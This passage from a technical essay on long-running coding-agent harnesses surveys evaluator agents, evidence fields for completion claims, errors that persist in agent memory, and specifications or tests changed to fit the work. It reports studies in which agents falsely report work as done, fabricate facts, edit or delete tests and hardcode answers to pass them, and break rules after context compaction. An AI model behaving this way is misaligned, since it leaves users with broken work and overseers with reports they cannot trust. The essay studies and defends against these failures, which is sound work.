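Rajasekaran borrowed an idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces something and another judges it. In the first experiments, on web design, an evaluator agent opened each page in a browser, scored it on four written criteria and sent a critique to the agent that made it. This repeated for 5 to 15 rounds. Scores rose and then leveled off, though Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last.

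For whole applications, Anthropic's system uses three agents and works through the project in "sprints", each covering one feature:

1. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It is ambitious about scope but leaves out detailed implementation, because a wrong technical detail at this stage would carry over into everything that follows.
2. The generator proposes what it will build in the sprint and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. This "sprint contract" defines "done" before the generator writes any code.
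3. The generator builds the feature, reviews its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator clicks through the running program in an automated browser, as a user would. It tests the interface, the server and the database against the contract.
5. The evaluator grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a hard threshold. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives detailed feedback.

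Contracts can be quite specific. One sprint, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria.

The chat application's search feature already had four test steps in its list entry, and a contract for it might look much the same. But a different agent would carry out the steps. That agent would first click the search button, nothing would happen, and the sprint would fail.

### Results and costs

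Rajasekaran gave the three-agent system and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program that makes 2D retro games. The single agent's program looked about right at first. In play mode, the game's characters appeared on screen but did not respond to input, because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. The agent had failed in much the same way as session 12, but on the program's central feature.

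The three-agent system's program worked. Rajasekaran could move a character and play, although the character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it and later got stuck behind a large wall. This run cost over 20 times as much as the single agent's, presumably in part because the program was larger. The planner had expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound effects, animation and an AI-assisted level designer.

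This is only one pair of runs, judged by the system's designer. The evaluator was not the only difference between them, and the longer specification could account for part of the improvement. The logs are better evidence for the evaluator itself, because they show it working through each sprint's contract and filing bugs specific enough for the generator to fix without further investigation.

### How well models judge finished work

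The evaluator needed a lot of adjustment before it was useful. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed edge cases. Rajasekaran repeatedly read its logs, looked for judgments that a person would have made differently and rewrote its prompt. After several rounds the grading was reasonable, but the finished programs still had small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator had not tested thoroughly. Rajasekaran argues for the design on the grounds that making a separate evaluator skeptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

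Newer evidence suggests that adding a second model achieves little by itself. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of their ten models 2,180 finished implementations to accept or reject. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart by the same model for the same request. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. Cuadron and Gupta summarize each reviewer with Youden's $J$:

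$$J = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}) + P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - 1$$

A perfect reviewer has a score $J$ of 1, and one that decides by tossing a coin scores 0. No model scored above 0.15. Since half the code was correct, a reviewer's accuracy is $(1+J)/2$, so the best model was right no more than 57.5 percent of the time. The average was 53 percent. Writing tests didn't help much, since the reviewers' tests rejected the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 4 to 19 percent of the pairs.

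These reviewers probably had a harder job than Anthropic's evaluator. All the wrong code had already got past the agent that wrote it, and a character that doesn't respond to the keyboard is easier to notice than many of the errors that only a hidden test reveals. The reviewers also hadn't gone through rounds of tuning. Still, the results are a poor sign for any plan to record a second model's judgment of correctness as the work's status.

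A stronger generator can make the evaluator unnecessary for some tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone, and is overhead otherwise. It still helped, for example, when the agents built a music production program in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in its next round, that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

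To apply this advice, a developer has to know which tasks those are. The agent can't be trusted to identify them, because the current models that Cuadron and Gupta tested could barely tell wrong work from correct work. The developer would need results from similar tasks that had been checked some other way.

### What an outside verdict changes

Cuadron and Gupta also tried a simple outside check. They arranged the requests in 280 chains of 20, where each request builds on the code from the one before. In one version of the experiment, an agent that failed a request was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work. The share of chains that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51 to 59 percent on average. Gains ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models, and three were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

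The message helped because agents rarely found the errors otherwise. It raised the share of newly failing tests that they repaired during the next request from between 8 and 30 percent, depending on the model, to between 28 and 60 percent. But agents making repairs without knowing what was wrong also broke some working tests. The share of chains in which this happened at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

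Adding detail to the message helped more than repeating it. Cuadron and Gupta sent two models the bare message for up to eight rounds, and more than 40 percent of the failures remained. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

Occasional false alarms did little harm. When the experimenters also rejected one correct submission in ten at random, chain completion fell by at most 2 points. Rejecting half of the correct submissions erased most of the gain. The strict GPT reviewers rejected about half of the correct code and, unlike the hidden tests, also accepted some wrong code.

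### Evidence fields and "could not check"

Most projects don't have hidden tests for every feature, but a harness can still run a test and fill in the status field itself instead of leaving that to the agent. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, distinguishes "computational" checks, such as tests and type checkers, from "inferential" ones, such as code review by a model. Computational checks finish in milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results, so a harness can run them after every change. Inferential checks are slower, more expensive and less consistent, but they can judge things that a fixed test can't.

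Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, takes a model for such a gate from a study in which Xinya Du asked Claude Code to write faster versions of numerical programs. A session counted as a success only if the new program compiled, matched the original on freshly generated random inputs and ran faster. Nothing the agent reported affected the score, and it couldn't tailor its program to the inputs because they didn't exist yet. This works well when the original program supplies the right answers. A chat application has no such reference, so someone has to write the test, and if the agent writes it, the test may contain the agent's own mistake. An agent can also change an existing test to fit its work.

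A test run can also end without a verdict because it times out or its output is cut off. Zafar, who builds tools for agents at the database company ClickHouse, observes that most setups treat this as success because nothing failed. Zafar's open-source program Loom therefore gives one of three answers to a claim about code: `confirmed`, `refuted` or `not_established`. If an agent claims that a function has callers and Loom finds none, Loom answers `not_established`, because its index can miss indirect calls. When Loom reviews a whole change, it reports known gaps first. If there are none but some check did not finish or could not decide, the verdict is `unsettled`. Loom can report that the change is covered only when every check has run in full.

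The `passes` field has no room for a third answer, or for the evidence behind the first two. Yang and colleagues propose that a completion claim should name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. Progress records should also list pending checks separately from established results. An entry of this kind for the search feature could look like this:

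```json
{
  "description": "Search past conversations",
  "status": "not_established",
  "version": "commit 4e1b9c2",
  "evidence": "Server query for 'invoice' returned both matching conversations",
  "record": "logs/session-12-search.txt",
  "pending": [
    "Click the search button",
    "Open a conversation from the results"
  ]
}
```

In session 15, the agent would have seen that nobody had clicked the button and could have tried it before building the export.

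Two real cases show why an entry should include the record and the version. In one, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but that line shows only that the check ran, and a later check found a formatting error. In the other, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy in production, but the healthy result came from an older version without the fix.

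Yang and colleagues have not tested whether evidence fields change what people or agents do with a report. An agent can also fill in these fields carelessly or falsely, as it can with `passes`. An evidence field is more trustworthy if the harness copies in the test output, or if something compares the entry with the log.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to make that comparison. It uses GPT-6 Astra to read an agent's complete report along with the preceding conversation and tool results. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log and labels it "Faithful" or "Unfaithful", giving the evidence and its reasons. Yang's group based its instructions on the categories of false claims they had found in real sessions.

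The researchers tested it on 2,356 human-labeled claims from 409 reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

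The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector missed about 13 percent of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the faithful ones. In one success, an agent had reported a list with "infinite scroll", and FaithDetector found that the list loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim because the agent hadn't confirmed that a file existed, although a successful installation normally creates that file.

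These results are much better than those of the code reviewers in BOBA, though the scores aren't directly comparable. FaithDetector has an easier task because it checks whether the log supports a claim, while a reviewer has to work out whether the code is right.

The test also left out claims that the human annotators couldn't settle, and the researchers warn that the labels may share some of the detector's errors. They suggest running such a detector before an agent delivers its report, with a person making the final decision. They also warn that using it to train agents could teach the agents to evade it.

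FaithDetector never runs the program. It would probably have flagged "done and tested" in session 12, because the log contains no browser test. It would probably miss an entry that was correct when written but later became outdated, because the log from the original session fully supports it.

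## Mistaken beliefs written down as facts

Besides tracking whether work is finished, agents use their notes to record why a bug occurred, what a library can do or what the user wants, and some of these statements are guesses. An agent that reads a guess in a progress file has little reason to question it, whereas a user who reads it in a chat can object.

### How a guess becomes a rule

Suppose that in session 15, while building the export feature, the agent tries to save a Chinese conversation as a PDF. The PDF library returns an error because its default font has no Chinese characters. Loading a font that includes them would fix this, but the agent guesses a different cause. The guess is then rewritten four times.

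| Where | Text | What this version loses |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | `font "Helvetica" has no glyph for U+4F60` | Nothing |
| Agent's working note | "3 March, session 15: PDF export failed on a Chinese conversation. The library probably doesn't support Chinese." | The observation |
| Summary at compaction | "3 March, session 15: PDF export failed on a Chinese conversation because the library doesn't support Chinese." | The confidence |
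| Progress file | "3 March: the PDF library doesn't support Chinese." | The provenance |
| Progress file, tidied in session 18 | "The PDF library doesn't support Chinese. Export Chinese conversations as plain text." | The date |

A glyph is the drawn form of a character, so the error message pointed to the font. Once the message is gone, an agent in a later session can't work out the real cause from the note and, without the word "probably", can't tell that the stated cause was a guess. An entry's provenance is where it came from, meaning whether an agent observed it, tested it, inferred it or was told it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, also includes the time of an entry and the rewriting that produced it. The date would matter even if the note were correct, because a newer version of the library might support Chinese.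 By session 18, the belief has also become an instruction.

No test in the feature list covers the entry about the PDF library. The false claim about search, by contrast, comes with four steps, and anyone who carries them out will discover the dead button. Later sessions export Chinese conversations as plain text, and that export passes its own test, so the agent can correctly mark all 200 features `true` while the note about the library stays wrong. An agent that believes the note also won't try another Chinese PDF, which is the experiment that would disprove it.

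Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found a similar pattern in experiments with small open-weight models. The models worked on synthetic tasks, each with a ledger showing which actions needed approval. After the harness compacted the history, Chu searched the agent's summary for requirements that were not in the ledger. The first set of tasks produced 64 summaries with such requirements. In 46 of them, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the action with approval, often as a guess such as "Before publishing, I might need approval". One summary listed requesting approval to publish on an internal wiki as a next step, although the ledger showed that no approval was needed. Chu found these links by matching words, and 61 of the 64 cases came from three task templates, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

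On a second set of tasks, the invented requirements mostly appeared after the system rejected a request. One agent asked for approval to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", and the system rejected the request because that was not a valid target. In its summary, the agent then told the next session to get explicit approval for publishing the release notes, although the ledger allowed anyone to publish them. Two instances of Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed unsupported requirements in 1.2 percent of one model's summaries and 2.4 percent of another's. The true rates may be higher, because they read only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged.

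The system prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval" but didn't name any, which left the agents to guess. When Chu replaced this sentence with one stating that only the rules or the user's request could require approval, the share of summaries with an unsupported requirement fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on the second set of tasks. The agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

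Software that manages an agent's memory can also remove the doubt from a tentative claim. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and store them. Kwon entered a casual remark, worded in five ways, that a user named Alice had been promoted to admin. Both products stored it as a confident statement every time. A simpler store that kept each message word for word preserved the tentative wording.

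### Kinds of mistaken entry

The agent that wrote the note about the PDF library saw a real failure but misidentified its cause. Unverified assumptions like this often cause coding agents to fail. *Failure as a Process* (2026) looked for the decisive error in 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. The most common single trigger, at 30.7 percent of runs, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or its environment. All the errors caused by a lack of competence together accounted for 32.8 percent.

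An agent can also misread its output, as the agent that reported "All clean" did. If someone saved the original output, a reader can check the agent's report against it.

Sometimes a program's output is misleading because it counts attempts as results. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't* (Leth, 2026) describes a website feature that notifies search engines when a page changes. The feature reported the number of pages it had tried to submit as the number submitted, although the service was rejecting all of them. A control for clearing cached pages likewise reported success for page names that matched nothing. Leth's notes for the same quarter listed three features with this defect. An agent that copied the submission count into a progress file would be quoting the log accurately, so comparing the two would not reveal the error, and someone would have to check with the search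 engine.

An agent can record details that it invented. In an example from *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026), an agent read a list of sample commands, such as "add new email to contacts", and stored a memory that the user had added an email address and checked Shell's stock price on 10 January 2024, though neither event had happened.

Other entries are true when an agent writes them but become false later. Kwon built conversations in which Alice really was an admin and later lost that status. Both memory products updated their records when the conversation mentioned the change, but when it happened in a session they did not receive, they kept the confident statement about her promotion in all four conversations. Nothing in the record marked the statement as old, and an agent that used it granted Alice access she was no longer entitled to.

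Agents can also draw bad lessons from accurate records. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gave agents useful material, such as problems they had already solved, and had them condense it into general lessons. The lessons went wrong partly because the agents grouped experiences that had little in common and then generalized from them. In the chat application, an agent might combine the font error with a timeout on a long English conversation and conclude that PDF export is unreliable.

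### Where mistaken beliefs start and how they travel

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) begins with an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. Because it believed it had asked Alex, it stopped all other work and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex to reply.

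To see how such errors develop, a separate instance of Claude read each of 95 failed runs in full. The runs came from systems in which several agents cooperate, mostly on questions that require research. For each run, Claude recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, how the error spread, and whether anything contradicted it.

The errors usually came early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through a run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agent's knowledge of the task, such as its plan, its list of facts or its belief about what a web page showed. The most common path from there had three stages:

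1. An agent forms a mistaken belief about the task.
2. It passes the belief to another agent in a message.
3. An agent acts on it, for example by calling a tool.

The annotations also record how each error began. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42 percent, and fabrications for 26 percent. The fabrications included facts that an agent had never looked up and placeholder inputs, such as `path_to_local_copy`, that a tool accepted before reporting success. Misread or ignored observations made up another 11 percent. The visible failure came a median of 8.5 steps after these errors, compared with 5 steps after fabrications. The remaining errors came from garbled handoffs, faulty instructions and problems with tools or outside systems.

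In 68 runs, or 72 percent, evidence contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did notice a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, and no response fully removed the error.

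The study shows how errors develop in failed runs, but not how often agents' beliefs are wrong in general, because successful runs may contain just as many mistaken beliefs that agents corrected or never used. The handoffs were also messages between agents within one task, while a progress file passes from one session to the next, though in both cases the recipient may see only the conclusion. No human checked the annotations. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues compared the annotations for 88 runs with existing human labels for the step that decided the failure. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the label in 59 percent of them, but the two needn't match, since an error can begin well before the decisive step.

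### What goes missing when an agent rewrites its memory

TrustMem, the system that Yang, Paul and colleagues developed, trains a small model to maintain a memory while it reads a long text piece by piece. For each new passage $c_t$, the model makes a set of edits $a_t$ that turn the old memory $M_{t-1}$ into a new one, $M_t$. A judge model receives this information and looks for three kinds of error:

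- **Omission:** the new memory is missing key information from the passage.
- **Corruption:** an edit changes, contradicts or misattributes a fact that the passage or the old memory supports.
- **Hallucination:** an edit adds a substantial fact that neither supports.

On 463 test items, TrustMem made a major omission in 8.08 percent of its updates, a major corruption in 0.14 percent and a major hallucination in 0.01 percent. The published improvements imply that the best competing system on each measure had a rate of about 13.5 percent for omissions, 0.7 percent for corruptions and 0.02 percent for hallucinations.

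Omission is the most common error because memory has to be much shorter than its source. Every update leaves something out, which may be a fact that someone needs later. Corruption and hallucination require the model to write something false, which it does much less often.

An omission can still turn a true statement into a false one. One passage said that nothing of the mosaics in the Church of the Holy Sepulchre had survived, but that a visiting abbot had left a description of them. A competing system stored only that the abbot had described lively mosaics covering the walls and dome. It left out that the mosaics were lost, which counts as a corruption under the judge's definitions.

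A lost "probably" is harder to classify because the judge's instructions don't mention how certain a statement is. They define key information as facts, dates, numbers, constraints and similar items, and don't count minor differences in wording as errors. The judge might therefore accept "the library doesn't support Chinese" as a fair summary of a guess, so the low corruption rate doesn't show that memories preserve uncertainty. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and errors it missed could partly explain rates this close to zero. The texts were mainly encyclopedia passages, dialogues and labeled examples, so the results are weak evidence about debugging notes.

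### Recording observation, inference and confidence separately

An obvious remedy is to give each part of the note its own field. Session 15 could have written:

```text
OBSERVED:  PDF export of a Chinese conversation failed:
           font "Helvetica" has no glyph for U+4F60
INFERRED:  The PDF library doesn't support Chinese
CERTAINTY: Guess; no other font tried
AS_OF:     3 March, session 15, library version 2.1
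```

An agent in a later session could see from this that it should try another font. Wang and colleagues also propose recording which conclusions depend on a fact, so that a change to the fact invalidates them too. In their study, Claude judged provenance to be the most direct control in 20 of the 95 failures, more than any other measure. Most of these were fabrications, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected. But this judgment came from reading the runs, and nobody repeated them with the rule in place. Provenance would help less when agents already had adequate information but made wrong decisions.

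There is better evidence that labeled fields help preserve uncertainty when notes are compressed. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims in two forms, one with the source and certainty in labeled fields and the other with the same information in parentheses after the claim. A model compressed each claim together with seven unrelated notes into a total of 25 or 12 words. The same model then judged, without seeing the original form, whether the result presented the claim as fact, as uncertain or not at all. Kwon labeled 50 of the results by hand and agreed with the model on 86 percent.

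| Model and claims | Doubt survived, labeled fields | Doubt survived, parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, original 60 claims | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5, original 60 claims | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

Kwon published the prediction for the new claims before testing them. At the 25-word limit, Haiku turned 28 percent of the original claims in parentheses into plain facts, compared with 11 percent of those in fields. Making the note longer without making the doubt more explicit did not help. Full sentences such as "This came from Y. It is unconfirmed" may work as well as labels, since Kwon detected no difference between them. Fields did worse when sources disagreed, because two conflicting accounts had to share one slot.

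The advantage was small when the compressing model had more room. Even with fields, Haiku dropped the doubt, or the whole claim, about 70 percent of the time. Both models came from the same company.

Labels added an average of only 12 characters per note in this test. Repairing a note afterwards takes more computation. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon had a model restore missing qualifications before compression, which used 23.4 percent more input tokens and changed none of the final results. Recording the uncertainty in detail also takes more computation, because later steps have to read it all. A single confidence score is shorter, but *LProp* (2026) points out that it leaves out the alternatives an agent would need to revise its belief. The note "60 percent sure that the library doesn't support Chinese" would not lead a later session to check the font. To keep those alternatives, *Belief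 Memory* (2026) stores several possible conclusions with their probabilities. An agent that kept only the most likely conclusion acted on overconfident and often incorrect memories.

Recording doubt in a note is useful only if the next agent takes it into account. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave five models a false note about Alice's access rights. When the note said Alice was an admin, every model wrongly granted access at a rate of 0.81. When it said she was "probably an admin", the rate fell to zero for two Claude models and to between 0.24 and 0.40 for the other three. Adding "reportedly" instead made no difference for four of the five. In a related test, a warning that nobody had verified the note didn't change two models' decisions. The same kind of warning on a correct note made one model refer 74 percent of requests to a person unnecessarily.

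Keeping the doubt in the sentence itself worked better. When Kwon told the model writing the memory to preserve the speaker's hedges, the rate of wrongly granted access fell from 0.45 to 0.10. Agents still acted on statements the speaker had made confidently. The drop is the most direct evidence that recording confidence improves later decisions, though it comes from constructed access requests rather than a software project.

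None of these experiments tested a separate field for what the agent observed, such as an error message. A certainty field helps when an agent knows it is guessing. If the agent in session 15 had been sure of its diagnosis, it would have recorded the wrong cause as certain, and only the error message would have led a later session to the font.

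## Specifications and tests changed to fit the work

An evaluator can catch a false entry by carrying out the steps on the feature list, but only while those steps still describe what the user asked for. Suppose the agent in session 12 had replaced the four test steps for search with one: "Query the server and check that it returns matching conversations." It has already run that query, so it can truthfully set `passes` to `true` and attach the output as evidence. An evaluator in a later session repeats the query, gets the two conversations about invoices and correctly finds that the step passes, but users still can't search. Repeating the check won't reveal the problem because the error is in the step itself, so someone has to compare the new step with the original four.

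In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) measured how far an agent's work can depart from a task when the agent tests against its own version of it. Dhuri gave four coding agents small programming tasks, with and without a page of general coding rules. One rule, to do exactly what the task asked, conflicted with another, to add idempotency keys, which stop a server from processing a repeated request twice. Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, added the keys, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, it reported that all tests passed, which was true of its own tests, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Those 11 steps came from only four programs, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's view of which rule should take precedence.

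### Four forms of change

| Form | Example | What a later check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement deleted | The agent removes the search entry, leaving 199 features. | Every feature on the list passes. |
| Requirement reworded | "Search past conversations" becomes "The server can search past conversations." | The server can do this. |
| Test weakened or removed | The agent deletes the step "Click the search button". | The remaining steps pass. |
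| Constraint lost in a summary | The user's instruction to test in the browser is missing after compaction. | The agent has no instruction left to break. |

An agent can change how a test checks correctness without deleting it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists methods such as skipping the test, changing its expected output, or altering its fixtures (the prepared data it runs on) or golden files (saved outputs it compares with new ones).

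A model can reword a specification by accident. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), a model receives a list of edits and returns a complete revised specification. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve unrelated requirements, but according to the paper, this does not prevent the model from changing other parts of the document.

Sometimes an agent leaves a requirement's wording unchanged but interprets it as permitting something easier. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that read a requirement as allowing new data to overwrite a structured field and called its choice "a judgment call". If the agent then writes its interpretation into the progress file, agents in later sessions may treat that interpretation as the requirement.

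### Legitimate changes of plan

Users change their minds, and an agent has to adapt. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) uses tasks whose requirements arrive in stages, and its reference solutions must still pass the checks for earlier stages. Developers in the *Waypoint* (2026) study reviewed an agent's plan before the agent wrote any code, and some added requirements, such as keeping deleted items in the trash for 30 days. A plan that a developer has accepted is a record of what the developer allowed.

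A change to the specification is legitimate if someone with authority over it approved the change. Cutting the browser steps is a change of plan if the user decided that the search page can wait for the next version, but it lowers the standard if the agent cuts them because the button doesn't work. The resulting text can be exactly the same in both cases, so later sessions can tell them apart only if the record includes the approval.

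For the same reason, counting edited tests does not measure tampering. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 performance fixes in which coding agents had changed tests. In 56 percent the agents only added test cases, in 25 percent they modified existing ones, and in 19 percent they did both. They removed tests in three fixes. Many of the modifications were regenerated golden files from a single project. Regenerating a golden file is routine when the program's output is supposed to change, but if the new output is wrong, the test will then accept it.

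### Agents that delete or edit tests

The prompt in Anthropic's 2025 harness included the rule "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". According to the prompt, as quoted in ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, doing so could lead to missing or buggy functionality. Anthropic published no figures on how often its agents had removed or edited tests, or on how much the rule helped.

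In the Transluce case where an agent deleted an integration test, the agent was removing a program's auto-commit mode and converting the tests that relied on it. After deleting the test that failed, it reasoned that "most of the core functionality remains intact", and its report listed 16 converted tests from the same file. A user could correct the report in a minute, but the deletion may last much longer because the next person or agent to run the tests will not see the failure.

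*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this under pressure by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. The prompt told agents to follow the task and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time when the researchers had changed one expected answer and 54 percent when they had added a contradictory test. On smaller, self-contained problems with one changed answer, it cheated only 2.9 percent of the time. In the tasks with contradictory tests, editing the tests was the main method in more than 79 percent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also cheated without touching the tests, for example by writing code that recognized a test's input and returned the expected answer.

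These models are now several generations old. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on nine programming problems with defective tests, some of which rejected valid solutions. Gomez counted a run as a hack if the agent edited the test files or hardcoded an answer. Each row in the table covers 360 runs.

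| What the agent received | Runs with a hack |
|---|---|
| No extra help | 23.6% |
| A brief rule in the prompt | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting defects | 15.0% |
| A written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

The policy reduced hardcoding by 76 percent but test editing by only 34 percent. With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely. The two that still hacked were both Gemini models.

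The 23.6 percent baseline overstates how often models in general hack, because Gomez had dropped six other models that rarely hacked in a first screening. Both studies also used tests that were wrong, so an agent could not always pass honestly. When Gomez ran problems with sound tests as a comparison, hacking fell close to zero. The results therefore suggest that an agent is most likely to change a test when it conflicts with the task, but they don't give a rate for ordinary projects.

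### Constraints lost when an agent summarizes its history

When a constraint is lost in compaction, nobody edits the specification, but the agent can no longer see part of it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether this loss causes agents to break rules. Seven models each received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then did enough other work to trigger compaction, and then got a request that would break the rule. They never broke it with the full history in context, but did so in 30 percent of runs after compaction. For five of the models, a judge model checked whether the rule had survived compaction. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it had survived and in 38 percent of the 315 where it had not. Some of these runs included planted text meant to push the rule out of the summary.

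Chen also edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary left the rule out and never when Chen put it back. Similarly, the agents in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) overstepped their limits 87 percent of the time when the summary omitted the constraints, and never when the summary kept them or the agents had the full context.

In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing private data, by 6 points. Models often follow these norms without being told. "Test in the browser before you mark a feature as done" is a local rule, like the company-specific ones.

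Salle and colleagues suggest that during compaction, a model keeps what it needs to continue a task and drops what it needs only to continue it correctly. But they also found that the agents that cheated on ProgramBench started cheating before the first compaction, so a rule lost in compaction can't explain why they started.

### Protections, from weakest to strongest

**A rule in the prompt** is easy to add, but its wording matters a great deal. On the smaller problems, Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts that all prohibited modifying the tests. GPT-5 cheated more than 85 percent of the time with the two loosest prompts and 1 percent of the time with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With that same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time, and GPT-5 cheated in 54 percent of tasks on real software projects. Compaction can also remove a rule.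 Chen found no increase in violations after compaction when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserved, but a 45-point increase when it was in a memory entry.

A structured format mainly reduces accidental damage. Anthropic observed that models overwrite JSON less often than Markdown, but gave no numbers. One plausible reason is that an agent can update a single JSON field without rewriting the text around it. Prabaker and Wilson point out that the format does not prevent destructive edits. An agent can rewrite `steps` as easily as `passes`.

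**Keeping a fixed brief separate from the changing state** protects the brief from being lost in a summary. In *Two Files Keep a Long /goal Run Alive*, Phoenix (2026) puts the definition of done, the working rules and the files that the agent must not touch in `GOAL.md`. The agent updates each item's status and latest score in `state.json`, and reads the brief again after compaction. Anthropic's later harness similarly inserts the original specification into the builder's and evaluator's sessions at regular intervals.

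Instructions that a user gives halfway through a job won't be in the brief unless something adds them. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues had a small model pick out constraints from the user's messages and attach them to every summary. This preserved more than 90 percent of the constraints, and correct answers to test questions about following them rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes a similar system that copies labeled constraints unchanged. That system can still lose a constraint that its classifier fails to recognize or that doesn't fit in the available space.

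An agent can still edit or ignore a separate brief. In the email experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent still made unapproved deletions in 13 out of 100 sessions when the user's instruction was repeated after compaction, down from 30 without the repetition.

**Letting an agent edit only the status field** would prevent it from deleting or rewording entries. In Anthropic's harness, this restriction is only an instruction. To enforce it, the harness would have to block direct edits to the file and give the agent a tool that changes only `passes`. The agent could still mark a broken feature as passing, unless the harness sets the status itself, as in a design from walkinglabs. Even then, if the test is a script in the repository, the agent may be able to edit it.

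**Comparison with the original version** can reveal any of these edits. Bernstein's *feature contract* stores a hash of the feature list in an audit log. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character changes the code, so an agent can't add, remove or weaken an entry unnoticed. The comparison must cover the test scripts as well as the list, and the agent must not be able to replace the stored hash. A mismatch shows only that something changed, so a person still has to decide whether the change was justified.

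**Making the specification read-only for the agent** prevents the agent from changing it to fit the work. Zhong and colleagues approximated this by restoring the original tests before scoring. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still cheat in the code they wrote to pass the tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Write protection also can't stop an agent from interpreting a requirement too loosely, and it prevents the agent from correcting mistakes already in the specification.

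### Changing a specification that is wrong

A serious objection to freezing specifications is that they contain many mistakes. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a plan for changing the architecture of a program with 717,000 lines of code. After drafting the plan, the agent checked it against the code in 14 sessions. It made about 85 corrections (the counts for some sessions are estimates), and the number of files affected grew from 110 to 160. The developer froze the specification only after the agent found nothing more to fix in the last session. Prabaker and Wilson report a similar problem with Anthropic's early feature lists, which could contain hundreds of entries and forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

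A frozen mistake also leaves the agent unable to satisfy both the test and the task, as in the situation Zhong and Gomez created. In 70 of Gomez's runs, the agent edited a test file and still submitted a correct solution. But a user who doesn't know about the edit can't tell these runs from ones where the agent hid a failure.

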